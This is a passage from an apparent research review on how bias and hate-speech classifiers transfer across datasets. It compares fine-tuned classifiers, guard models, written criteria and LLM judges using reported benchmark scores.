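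Style could still play some part, since BEC-Pro consists of simple constructed sentences. But Llama Guard 3 scored no higher than 1 on WinoBias and Winogender, two other datasets about gender and occupation. A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture, also shows the effect of Llama Guard 3's safety training. With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 8B missed 2% of all biased texts and wrongly flagged 75% of unbiased ones, while Llama Guard 3 missed 36% and wrongly flagged 19%.

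### Why more of the old data does not help

If only the style has changed, a developer can add varied texts labelled under the same rule. A change in the definition requires new or corrected labels, because adding more text with the old labels only trains the classifier to apply the old definition more exactly.

Written criteria in a prompt might reduce the need for new labels, but Llama Guard 3's results show that a model may not follow them. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) warns that if every training example from a dataset comes with the same criteria, a model can learn to use them to identify the dataset without learning to apply them.

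### Disagreement among annotators limits every score

If annotators disagree about a text, no classifier can reliably predict the label one of them will give it. Let q be the probability that an annotator calls a text biased. The best possible guess is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, and the highest achievable accuracy is the average of this probability over all texts.

In Sap and colleagues' original collection, pairs of workers agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time. If all posts were equally hard, each worker would give the more common answer about 86% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76. A classifier that always gave the more common answer would then match one worker's label 86% of the time and the majority vote of three workers about 95% of the time. But workers disagree mostly on borderline posts, so these limits are rough.

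The limit applies within a dataset as well as across datasets, so it explains a drop in score only if the new labels are less consistent. That can easily happen, because some datasets leave out sentences that annotators disagree on. Shejole and Bhattacharyya kept the neutral sentences for StereoDetect only if all three annotators agreed on them, which removes hard cases that a classifier will meet in ordinary text. Annotators on one project may also share labeling habits. A classifier can learn these habits, and predictions that follow them may be counted as errors on another project's data.

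### How far studies have separated the causes

Each of the better experiments isolates one cause of the loss. Yoder and colleagues kept the source datasets fixed and changed the targeted group, so theirs is the best evidence that a missing axis does harm by itself. Zhao and colleagues used rewritten tweets to change the style while keeping the targeted group the same. Llama Guard 3's results come closest to isolating the effect of the definition.

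None of these studies measures two causes on the same texts, and their scores are not comparable, so we don't yet know how many of the 22.6 points that King and colleagues' classifier lost on LGBTQ+ sentences came from each cause. The causes also tend to occur together. Zhao and colleagues show that platforms differ in both whom their hateful posts attack and how explicit those posts are, so changing platforms usually changes both.

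In Muhamad and Sari's results, BERT fell 18 to 27 points short even though the datasets shared seven of nine axes. A loss of about 20 points between two datasets is therefore weak evidence of a missing axis, unless the classifier loses much less on the axes that both datasets cover.

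## Does adding more axes to the training data solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for a missing axis is to add training texts about it. *PersonaHate* attributes uneven detection partly to training data that cover too few target groups. It argues that a wider range of targets exposes a detector to more framings and stereotypes, some of which carry over to other groups and datasets. Majumdar and colleagues add that laws such as the EU AI Act push developers to check their data for bias, but a detector that covers only two or three axes cannot check for bias against all protected groups.

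Some earlier results support this view. Training on all three of King and colleagues' datasets removed nearly all of the drop in performance between them. Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better on Twitter when the academic datasets and the tweets had similar targets.

### Nine axes from twelve datasets

Majumdar and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether covering many axes helps. Their benchmark combines 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets, labeled on nine axes. About 70% of the texts are biased, and about 12% of the biased ones target more than one axis. Gender, race, sexual orientation and religion are the most common targets, and physical appearance is the least common.

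They compared small models fine-tuned on the training half with much larger general models that were given a written policy on each axis, with or without labelled examples. In the table, "weighted" means that errors on rare axes count more, and axis F1 is the average F1 over the nine axes.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Yes/no F1 | Axis F1 | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
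| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 0.847 | 0.527 | 83.4 | 55.7 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 0.954 | 0.557 | 88.8 | 75.1 | 591 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ten examples | 0.925 | 0.552 | 87.4 | 63.0 | 630 |
| GLM-4 9B, ten examples | 0.977 | 0.775 | 87.0 | 75.5 | 385 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.918 | 0.299 | 90.8 | 81.3 | 13 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.903 | 0.221 | 91.2 | 82.8 | 36 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned, weighted | 0.967 | 0.325 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 36 |
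| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned, weighted | 0.953 | 0.225 | 93.8 | 83.3 | 102 |

RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, beats a prompted model 560 times its size and runs about 40 times as fast. The prompted models find roughly as many biased texts as RoBERTa-base does, but they wrongly flag more than half of the unbiased ones.

Much of this advantage may come from familiarity with the twelve datasets. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had an axis F1 of 55.7 with no examples, 57.0 with ten random examples from the training half, and 75.1 with the ten examples most similar to the text in question. Random examples also illustrate the task, so most of the gain probably comes from seeing how annotators labelled very similar text. A fine-tuned classifier learns the annotators' labelling habits during training. Neither kind of model would have such similar examples for a dataset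 outside the twelve.

The scores on individual datasets show the same pattern. The weighted DeBERTa-v2-XL has a yes/no F1 of 100 on BEC-Pro and WinoQueer, which consist of template sentences, but only 77 on StereoSet. A classifier that flagged every StereoSet text as biased would score 67 if half of the texts are biased, as the dataset's pairs of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes imply.

Three of the datasets (CrowS-Pairs, the Implicit Hate Corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus) contribute only biased texts, 9,397 in total, or about 29% of all the biased texts. A classifier can get these right by recognising the source, without detecting the bias. This matters most for rare axes such as age, which only four of the datasets cover. Three of those four are the ones without unbiased texts, so nearly all the examples of harmless text about older people come from BBQ, and these are short template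 stories about two people. Although the training data cover age, a classifier can learn little from them about how people ordinarily write about it.

Since both halves of the benchmark share their sources, none of these scores measures transfer to a new one.

### Some covered axes remain much harder than others

Even within the benchmark, coverage does not produce equal detection. Majumdar and colleagues measured the difference in recall between the best and worst axis. For RoBERTa-large it was 0.31. To reduce it, they changed the penalty for each output to:

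penalty = −w × [α × y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the correct label for the axis (1 or 0) and p is the predicted probability. The weight α is larger for rare axes, and w corrects for the imbalance between biased and unbiased texts. If α were 10 for age and w were 1, giving an age stereotype a probability of 0.2 would produce a loss of 16.1 instead of 1.61.

The weights cut the gap in recall between the best and worst axes from 0.31 to 0.19 for RoBERTa-large and from 0.49 to 0.19 for RoBERTa-base. They also caused more false alarms, and they lowered DeBERTa-v3-large's axis F1 from 81.7 to 77.6. Chance inflates the gap somewhat, because the gap compares only the highest and lowest of nine scores and some axes have few test texts.

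A shortage of examples does not explain which axes the models handle worst. The fine-tuned models have their lowest F1 on nationality, although eight of the twelve datasets cover it, and their scores on physical appearance are also consistently low. They do best on socioeconomic status, one of the rarer axes. The nationality score may be low because the benchmark labels insults to Mexicans as nationality bias but insults to Hispanic people as racial bias. If so, more texts about nationality would help only if they made the boundary between the two axes clearer.

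### Texts that target two axes at once

A classifier may detect sexism and racism separately but fail on a text that attacks Black women. Majumdar and colleagues compared the miss rate on texts that target two axes with the miss rates on texts that target each axis alone, and reported the larger difference.

| Model | Gap between single axes | Gender with sexual orientation | Gender with race |
|---|---|---|---|
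| RoBERTa-large | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-large, weighted | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, weighted | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Some gap is unavoidable if a text counts as missed whenever the classifier misses either axis. With recalls of 0.95 and 0.90 and independent errors, a classifier would find both axes 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86% of the time, a gap of at most 0.10. RoBERTa-large's gap is much larger, at 0.44, likely because 88% of the biased training texts target a single axis, so the classifier learns that when one output is positive, the other eight are usually negative.

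These errors matter more for auditing than for moderation. A moderator still sees a text if the classifier detects only one of its two axes, but an auditor who counts attacks on each group would undercount attacks on people who belong to both.

Collecting examples of every combination soon becomes impractical. Nine axes form 36 pairs and 84 triples, and a tenth axis adds nine more pairs. The 34 individual groups form 561 pairs, so 500 texts per pair would total 280,500, six times the size of the benchmark.

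Llama's smaller gaps suggest that a classifier may not need an example of every pair. With only ten examples in its prompt, it still did better than the fine-tuned models on two-axis texts. A developer who needs to find such texts therefore has to choose between RoBERTa's lower false positive rate and Llama's more even detection.

### The long tail of groups within an axis

An axis can have thousands of training texts and still have very few about many of its groups. *PersonaHate* counts the target labels in HateXplain, which distinguishes 23 groups. The three most common groups receive 44.4% of the labels, and the ten least common receive 2.7%. In a sample of 10,000 labels, those ten would average 27 each. The largest group has 894 times as many labels as the smallest.

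Averages over an axis also hide differences between its groups. On HateBenchSet, the average F1 of the guard model Llama Guard 3 ranges from 78.3 for sexuality to 89.6 for religion, a difference of 11 points. For individual groups, it ranges from 63.5 for straight people to 92.8 for Christians, a difference of 29 points. A low score does not always mean that a group is rare in the training data, since safety training may teach a model to treat attacks on majority groups as less serious. Majumdar and colleagues evaluated only by axis, which would not reveal these differences, and they leave specific groups to future work.

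### Caste, and other axes that most lists omit

Caste is a major basis of discrimination in South Asia, but it is not one of the benchmark's nine axes. A text that demeans people for their caste therefore counts as unbiased unless someone labels it under another axis, such as race or religion.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on caste and eight other axes with about 45,000 prompts. The seven tasks ranged from openly choosing between two groups to filling in a blank. When asked whether a Brahmin (from a traditionally priestly caste) or a Chamar (from a caste long treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee, the models tended to refuse to answer. But they chose "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a person whom others considered pure and sacred.

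The stereotype score in the next table is the share of answered prompts in which a model chose the stereotyped option. The last column shows the number of published bias benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues counted for each axis.

| Axis | Stereotype score | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Political affiliation | 0.838 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.758 | 2 |
| Caste | 0.727 | 1 |
| Health | 0.724 | 2 |
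| Accent or dialect | 0.711 | 1 |
| Gender | 0.654 | 8 |
| Geography | 0.650 | 1 |
| Race | 0.606 | 7 |
| Religion | 0.581 | 4 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that axes with fewer benchmarks show stronger stereotyping, and suggest that developers work hardest on the biases that benchmarks measure. In their data, stereotyping is weaker for gender, race and religion than for most other axes, but it does not decline steadily with each additional benchmark. The three axes with at least four benchmarks average 0.61, against 0.73 for the other six. Among the less studied axes, those with two benchmarks score higher than those with one. The rank correlation over all nine axes is only −0.36, and chance would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time.

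Even a strong correlation would not show that adding benchmarks reduces stereotyping, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Gender, race and religion also receive more attention in law, public debate and the mostly Western text that models learn from. The prompts differ between axes too, and some may be more likely to elicit stereotyped answers. The type of task can also change the score substantially. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on decision tasks and 0.57 on sentence completion, a larger difference than between any two axes in the table.

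The study also measured what language models write, which is separate from how well a classifier detects bias. It shows that models produce caste stereotypes, and a classifier limited to the usual nine axes has no label for them.

Adding caste to the list would still leave open what counts as caste bias. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 8.7% of the caste prompts with negative descriptions such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive descriptions such as "pure". A classifier trained only on insults to lower castes could also miss praise that ranks one caste above another.

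### Adding stereotype labels to bias labels

Some researchers have tried to get more out of the existing axes before adding new ones. Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025) relabelled 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*. Three annotators decided separately whether each sentence contained a stereotype and whether it was biased. For example, they labelled "Women don't know how to drive" as "stereotype" but not "bias". The researchers then trained models with two output units, one for each question, so that both tasks shaped the same internal representation.

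Compared with training on bias labels alone, joint training raised macro-F1 on bias by 1.2 to 3.6 points for five of six models and lowered it by 0.7 points for Gemma 7B. The largest gains came when Tomar and colleagues combined StereoSet's stereotype labels with the media bias dataset BABE. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.9 to 84.2, but RoBERTa-large scored 85.7 without joint training, so the method may mostly have made up for Llama's low starting score.

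They also replaced the stereotype task with sentiment analysis, to check whether any second task would help. The table gives macro-F1 for bias on the ToxicBias dataset.

| Model | Bias only | With sentiment | With stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 62.2 | 63.6 | 65.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 55.4 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| BERT-large | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.1 |

Sentiment produced about half to three-quarters of the gain, so only the rest can come from stereotypes specifically. In the experiments with ToxicBias and BABE, Tomar and colleagues appear to have tested each bias classifier on held-out text from the dataset that supplied its bias labels. The results therefore show better learning within a dataset, not transfer to an unfamiliar one, although they describe the experiments as a test of generalisation across datasets. The method also did not reliably help with caste. The model trained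 on bias alone caught the bias in a claim that only perfect people become Brahmins, but the jointly trained model missed it.

### Spreading the same expressions over many targets

A threat or insult means much the same whoever it targets, so a classifier should recognise it when the target changes. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* shows that even a fairly large model, Gemma 2 9B, can fail to do this after being fine-tuned to mark threats in PLEAD, a set of 3,535 posts with labels for individual phrases. The model recognised "should be shot" in an attack on lesbians but missed the same words in a post about Indigenous Australians.

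As a remedy, they generated 364,261 posts in which every target appears equally often with every hostile expression, including in posts that reject the hostility. To limit the number of combinations, they used only 40 clusters of targets and hateful groups and 20 clusters of each other kind of phrase. A model trained on a sample of these posts marked threats almost as well on PLEAD (73.0) as on generated posts (76.1). The model trained on PLEAD scored 73.8 on PLEAD but only 56.6 on generated posts.

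The benefit was smaller for the full task of sorting posts into four kinds of hate speech or "not hateful". The researchers replaced three-quarters of the PLEAD training data with synthetic posts and tested the models on new targets and expressions, including attacks on pregnant people and veterans. Gemma's score rose from 46.2 to 49.2 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 46.8 to 49.5, but performance on PLEAD's own test posts fell by 12%. Models that also had to mark the relevant phrases gained about as much on the new posts and lost less than 2% on PLEAD's, so phrase labels seem more useful than the extra combinations alone.

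The test posts with new targets were also synthetic, and an expert who checked a sample found that only 76% of the posts in it had the right class label. The researchers did not test the method on a separate collection of posts written by people, so how well it works on such data is unknown.

### PersonaHate: synthetic data for 34 groups

*PersonaHate* addresses the shortage of data on some groups by generating about the same amount of text for every group. It selected 2,285 descriptions of imaginary speakers, some inferred from hateful 4chan posts and others taken from a general collection. It asked eight language models to write positive and negative monologues by these speakers about each of 34 groups. Six automatic judges labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four judges labelled it hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, with up to 1,000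 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group.

Unlike the two previous methods, this one has results on several outside datasets. The next table gives F1 scores before and after fine-tuning on PersonaHate. It lists HateBenchSet, which contains text by language models about the same 34 groups, separately from the average over three datasets of human-written posts (HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech).

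| Detector | HateBenchSet | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

The four detectors that had already been trained on hate speech data improved by 4 to 11 points on machine-written text. Their scores on human-written posts changed by between −0.8 and +2.0 points. Llama gained nearly 8 points on those posts, but it had not previously been fine-tuned for hate speech, so other training data might have helped it as much. HateXplain is also not a fully independent test, because the researchers used it to choose the four-judge threshold.

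To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of the amount of text, the researchers also trained DeBERTa-v3 on sets of equal size. They averaged its F1 over all four outside datasets.

| Training texts | Groups | Generating models | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7 |
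| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4 |

Covering more groups added about 2 points, while using eight generating models instead of one added 4 to 6, so variety in style helped more than variety in target groups. *PersonaHate* also reports a gain of 10.2 points from group coverage, but that figure matches the difference between training on 2,000 texts about one group and 10,000 texts about 34 groups, so it includes the effect of more data.

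A smaller test gives the most direct evidence for adding an axis. Age is not among the 34 groups, but it is one of six topics in New-Wave Hate, an outside benchmark of emerging forms of hate. Fine-tuning existing detectors on 540 generated, labelled texts about the six topics raised LFTW-RoBERTa's score on ageism from 40.0 to 54.4 and Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 42.5 to 61.5. Both gained less than 3 points on anti-Asian hate, where they had started at 75 or more.

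The comparison lacks a control group with 540 new texts on familiar targets. Both detectors also remained at least 18 points worse on ageism than on anti-Asian hate. Still, gaining 14 to 19 points on outside data by adding so few texts is a good reason to add an axis once a developer knows it is missing.

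## Do detectors without a fixed list of axes transfer better?

Adding an axis to a trained classifier means collecting labelled texts about it and retraining. Using a general language model may take less work, because the developer can put a definition of bias in the prompt with each text. To cover caste, the developer adds a sentence about caste to the definition, with no new dataset. This can work only if the model has already learned enough about caste and applies the prompt's definition instead of its own. Llama Guard 3 did not meet the second condition, because it kept applying its own definition of hate when a prompt supplied a broader one.

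### BiasGuard's criteria and training

Fan and colleagues, who included the ToxiGen classifier in their comparison of detectors, built their own detector, BiasGuard, around written criteria. They first prompt the model to name the group in a text and the behaviour linked to it. The model then compares the text with definitions of types of bias, and determines whether the sentence asserts a claim, reports someone else's view, denies a stereotype or is sarcastic. Finally, it applies seven rules, which include checking whether the text overgeneralises and whether it offers evidence. The last rule is to avoid "overprotective judgments", such as flagging a text that repeats a prejudice in order to criticise it.

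Both training stages used texts from RedditBias and ToxiGen. In the first, a 32-billion-parameter teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoned through the criteria four times for each text. Fan and colleagues checked its conclusions against the datasets' labels and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family on the reasoning.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote eight answers per text. Fan and colleagues paired answers that reached the correct label with answers that did not, and trained the model to prefer the correct ones. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses this loss for each pair:

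loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new/old probability of the correct answer) − ln(new/old probability of the wrong answer)])

"Old" refers to the model at the start of this stage. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the old one. At first both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. With β = 0.5, doubling the probability of the correct answer and halving that of the wrong one would lower the loss to 0.41.

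In both stages, reasoning is judged against the dataset's label, so the model can learn the labelling patterns of RedditBias and ToxiGen along with the criteria.

### Most of the gain comes from the criteria

The table gives accuracy in percent. BiasGuard's training used other texts from the first two datasets and none from the last three.

| Detector | ToxiGen | RedditBias | Implicit Toxicity | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Gab Hate Corpus |
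|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o with criteria | 68.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 59.6 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with criteria | 63.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 70.3 | 46.8 | 45.0 | 51.6 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek 32B with criteria | 70.8 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 93.6 | 68.0 |
| BiasGuard | 73.2 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

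BiasGuard scores between 71% and 81% on the three unseen datasets, where the ToxiGen classifier scored between 41% and 60%. But the three prompted models, given the criteria and no fine-tuning, do just as well on average, at 74.7% to 75.8% against BiasGuard's 75.4%. On the two datasets it trained on, BiasGuard averages 76.2%, and the prompted models average between 67.3% and 71.7%.

The criteria themselves raised the three models' averages on the unseen datasets by 17 to 28 points. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, GPT-4o's score rose from 58.0% to 80.8%, mainly because its rate of wrong positive predictions fell from 40.4% to 5.6%.

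DeepSeek 32B, BiasGuard's teacher, reaches 93.6% on that corpus with the criteria, while BiasGuard reaches 74.0%. Nearly all the scores there are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test set of about 250 texts and a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point gap. On Implicit Toxicity, however, BiasGuard beats its teacher by 19 points. Training on labels probably moved BiasGuard closer to some datasets' definitions of bias and further from others.

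Fan and colleagues report that training improved the 14-billion-parameter model. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, given only the criteria, matched BiasGuard's average on unseen datasets. A developer who expects unfamiliar text should probably write good criteria first, and fine-tune only if that improves results on new text.

Written criteria do not always prevent false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues also gave their prompted models criteria, but the models still flagged more than half of the unbiased texts. Fan and colleagues' prompt also explains when not to flag a text, which may account for part of the difference between the two studies' results. Fan and colleagues' unseen datasets were also public before the general models were released, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the texts.

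BiasGuard also relies partly on a list of axes. Its prompt distinguishes protected groups (religion, race and nationality) from "non-sensitive groups" such as occupations, so a sentence that calls software developers nerdy should not be flagged as biased. The main attraction of the approach is that a developer could change this distinction by editing one line. But Fan and colleagues report one score per dataset, not per axis, so their results do not show how well such an edit would work.

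### A checklist in place of one question

Girón and colleagues broke the definition of hate speech into ten yes/no questions, which a language model answers separately. The questions include whether a text targets people for a protected or inherent characteristic, uses a slur, blames a group for society's problems, or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. A small decision tree, trained on a labelled dataset, turns the ten answers into a verdict, so the model is never asked whether the text is hate speech. The questions stay the same for every dataset, and retraining the tree to fit a new dataset's definition takes almost no compute.

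The checklist usually beats asking the model directly whether a text is hateful. With Gemma 3 27B, AUC on HateXplain was 0.605 for the direct prompt and 0.802 for the checklist with trees trained on other datasets. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the only exception was Llama 3.1 8B on Stormfront. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its trees learned from labelled examples and the direct prompt included none.

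Fine-tuning is a stronger alternative to the checklist. The next table gives each detector's average AUC on the four datasets it was not trained on, with the checklist first and the fine-tuned model second.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.885, 0.890 | 0.897, 0.910 | 0.870, 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.885, 0.862 | 0.901, 0.658 | 0.883, 0.864 |
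| Stormfront | 0.854, 0.796 | 0.863, 0.809 | 0.846, 0.862 |

Across all eight language models and three training sets, the fine-tuned model had a higher AUC on other datasets than the checklist in 16 of 24 comparisons, including all eight with Measuring Hate Speech. Girón and colleagues emphasise a relative score, which divides AUC on another dataset by AUC on the training dataset. The checklist usually has the higher relative score, partly because its AUC on the training dataset is lower. With Gemma 3 27B and Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist's AUC rises from 0.846 on the training dataset to 0.870 elsewhere, while the fine-tuned model's falls from 0.913 to 0.889 but remains higher than the checklist's.

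The checklist seems most useful when the training data are narrow or fine-tuning may go wrong, as it probably did for Mistral 24B on HateXplain.

### Scoring how strongly a sentence stereotypes

The detector that Görge and colleagues compared with ALBERT-V2 on web text has a second step, which scores how strongly a sentence stereotypes. After Qwen-2.5-7B flags possible stereotypes, Llama 3.3 70B labels features of each one's wording, such as how general the claim is and whether its content is positive or negative. A linear regression turns these features into a score from 0 to 1, and sentences above a threshold count as stereotypes.

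On the 134 sentences from Small Heap, the second step raised accuracy from 68.7% to 79.9% and macro-F1 from 65.6 to 72.0. The published scores imply that it removed 23 of 38 false alarms but also discarded 8 of the 26 stereotypes that the first step had found. Görge and colleagues chose the threshold, 0.69, because it worked best on these same sentences, so the result is probably too optimistic. A classifier that never flagged anything would also be only about 2 points less accurate.

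Görge and colleagues then labelled a second sample of 150 sentences about age that the first step had flagged. The best macro-F1 was 60.1, again with the threshold that worked best on the sample (0.63). This sample is harder in one way, because it lacks the easy sentences that the first step rejected. It also leaves out any stereotypes that the first step missed. They attribute many of the false alarms to misread wording and to context, such as sentences that deny a stereotype.

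The detector's prompts need no training data for a new axis, but the full system needs a word list for each axis because it keeps only sentences that contain a listed word for a group. GPT-4.1 proposes the words and a person checks them, which is much less work than labelling a dataset. The final lists for age have 83 words for young people, 19 for middle-aged people and 81 for old people.

These lists limit what the system can find. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss a stereotype if the group is referred to by an unusual word or the stereotype runs over two sentences. They also reject "grandparents" as a word for old people, because some grandparents are 40. A search for age stereotypes would therefore probably skip "My grandfather's generation will never get the hang of smartphones", even if the language model could have judged it correctly.

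### Looking up known stereotypes

Another way to cover a new axis is to add examples that a detector can look up. In *BiasAlert*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a database of about 41,000 biased statements from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, sorted into seven types. For each text, the system retrieves the most similar statements, and a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on RedditBias uses them to judge whether the text is biased.

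On held-out RedditBias comments, retrieval raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 0.84. On CrowS-Pairs, which was not in the training data, accuracy was 0.70, below the 0.76 of OpenAI's Moderation API. The system named the right type of bias for every RedditBias comment it flagged, but for only half of the CrowS-Pairs sentences it flagged. Some of those errors may occur because CrowS-Pairs includes age and physical appearance, and the database has no type for either.

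Fan and colleagues report that BiasAlert detects religious bias well even though its fine-tuning data contain none. This is encouraging evidence that an axis can be added without retraining, but religion was missing only from the fine-tuning data, since the database BiasAlert retrieves from holds 4,077 statements about it. Detectors most need help with implied stereotypes, and Fan and colleagues note that the retriever can't match these with the statements they imply. They also call the database outdated.

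### Guard models that read a policy

Some guard models now take the policy as input along with the text to be classified. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning and returns a label.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counts as correct only if it is right under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI developed it from, so training a model to follow policies helped considerably. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. The evaluation uses BBQ to test the model's own answers, not its ability to detect bias in a text.

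*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a harder test. Models had to list every rule that a conversation broke, in ten domains including discrimination. The policies had three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the rules were independent. At the next, they had exceptions and extra conditions. At the hardest, the policies also used invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model listed exactly the right rules.

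| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| The same, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These scores understate how well a model would do for a developer who wants to add one sentence about age, because they require the model to judge every rule in a policy correctly. The easiest policies average 16 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only 52% of the time. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.5's 12.9% on invented concepts, with 33 rules per policy, corresponds to about 94% per rule, but a model that always reported no violations would be right on 79% of those rules.

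Once the rules had exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when given one rule at a time. A developer with nine axes may therefore do better with nine short prompts than with one long policy, though this takes nine times as many calls. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often matched keywords and treated claims the chatbot had only attributed to someone else, or had denied, as the chatbot's own. This error matters for bias detection.

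### Do language models flag too much?

A common objection to LLM judges is that they label too much as biased. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a language model used to study whether ChatGPT answers users differently according to their names. For example, a request for "ece" projects can produce ideas for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. When the judge was told which answer went to a woman and which to a man, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after the researchers swapped the genders.

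They reduced the problem by hiding from the judge who had received which answer, and asking which assignment, if either, would be a harmful stereotype. They also subtracted the share of pairs that went against the stereotype from the share that fitted it. If names had no effect and both kinds of answer were equally common, a quarter of pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and a quarter would do the reverse, so the net score would be 0. A moderator judging a single post has no second answer to compare it with, so this method works better for audits than for filters.

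Models can err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models on tweets. Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the tweets without hate speech, while Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive ones. None of four prompting styles corrected the errors across all three models. Zephyr estimated the share of hate speech exactly, but only because its many false alarms and misses cancelled out.

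Noisy text makes over-flagging worse. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares the verdicts of four LLM judges on clean and noisy versions of the same chatbot responses. Noise caused more false alarms than misses, and combining several kinds of noise increased false alarms by up to 2.5 times compared with any single kind. The judges differed about tenfold in robustness, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully. A judge tested only on clean benchmark sentences may flag too many forum posts.

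### Whose judgement does the model reproduce?

Eloundou and colleagues found that their LLM judge's ratings closely matched people's for gender bias, but less so for some kinds of racial bias. So an LLM judge can work better on some axes than others even though nobody fine-tuned it on a list of them. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports that agreement also varied with the target group on a related task, rating replies to hate speech, but no group had consistently higher or lower agreement.

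Recent LLM judges can agree closely with people on narrow tasks. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and a human annotator labelled 720 cases as "equal", "privileged" or "marginalized", and their labels matched in 98.8% of cases. The annotator was one of the study's authors and knew its hypotheses, so agreement with the general public could be lower.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026) gives a more typical figure for social bias in conversations. Its judge agreed with the majority of annotators 79% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 74% of the time. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge was better than a person, because a majority is easier to predict than an individual. If the labels were yes/no and all cases equally hard, an average annotator would match the majority of three others about 80% of the time, so the judge was about as good as one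 more annotator.

Annotators differ in background, and an LLM judge's labels may match those of some groups better than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 open models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and found that their judgements tended to match those of White, college-educated annotators. Telling a model to answer as a member of another group had little effect on average. A fine-tuned classifier also reproduces its annotators' views, but its developer can at least choose the annotators.

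A commercial general model's training probably covers bias much more broadly than any bias dataset. But while a developer can count the examples of age bias in a labelled dataset, they usually can't find out how much text about age bias the model was trained on, or which groups its safety training covered. A written definition of caste bias directs the model to look for it but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognise it.

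### The cost of reading every text

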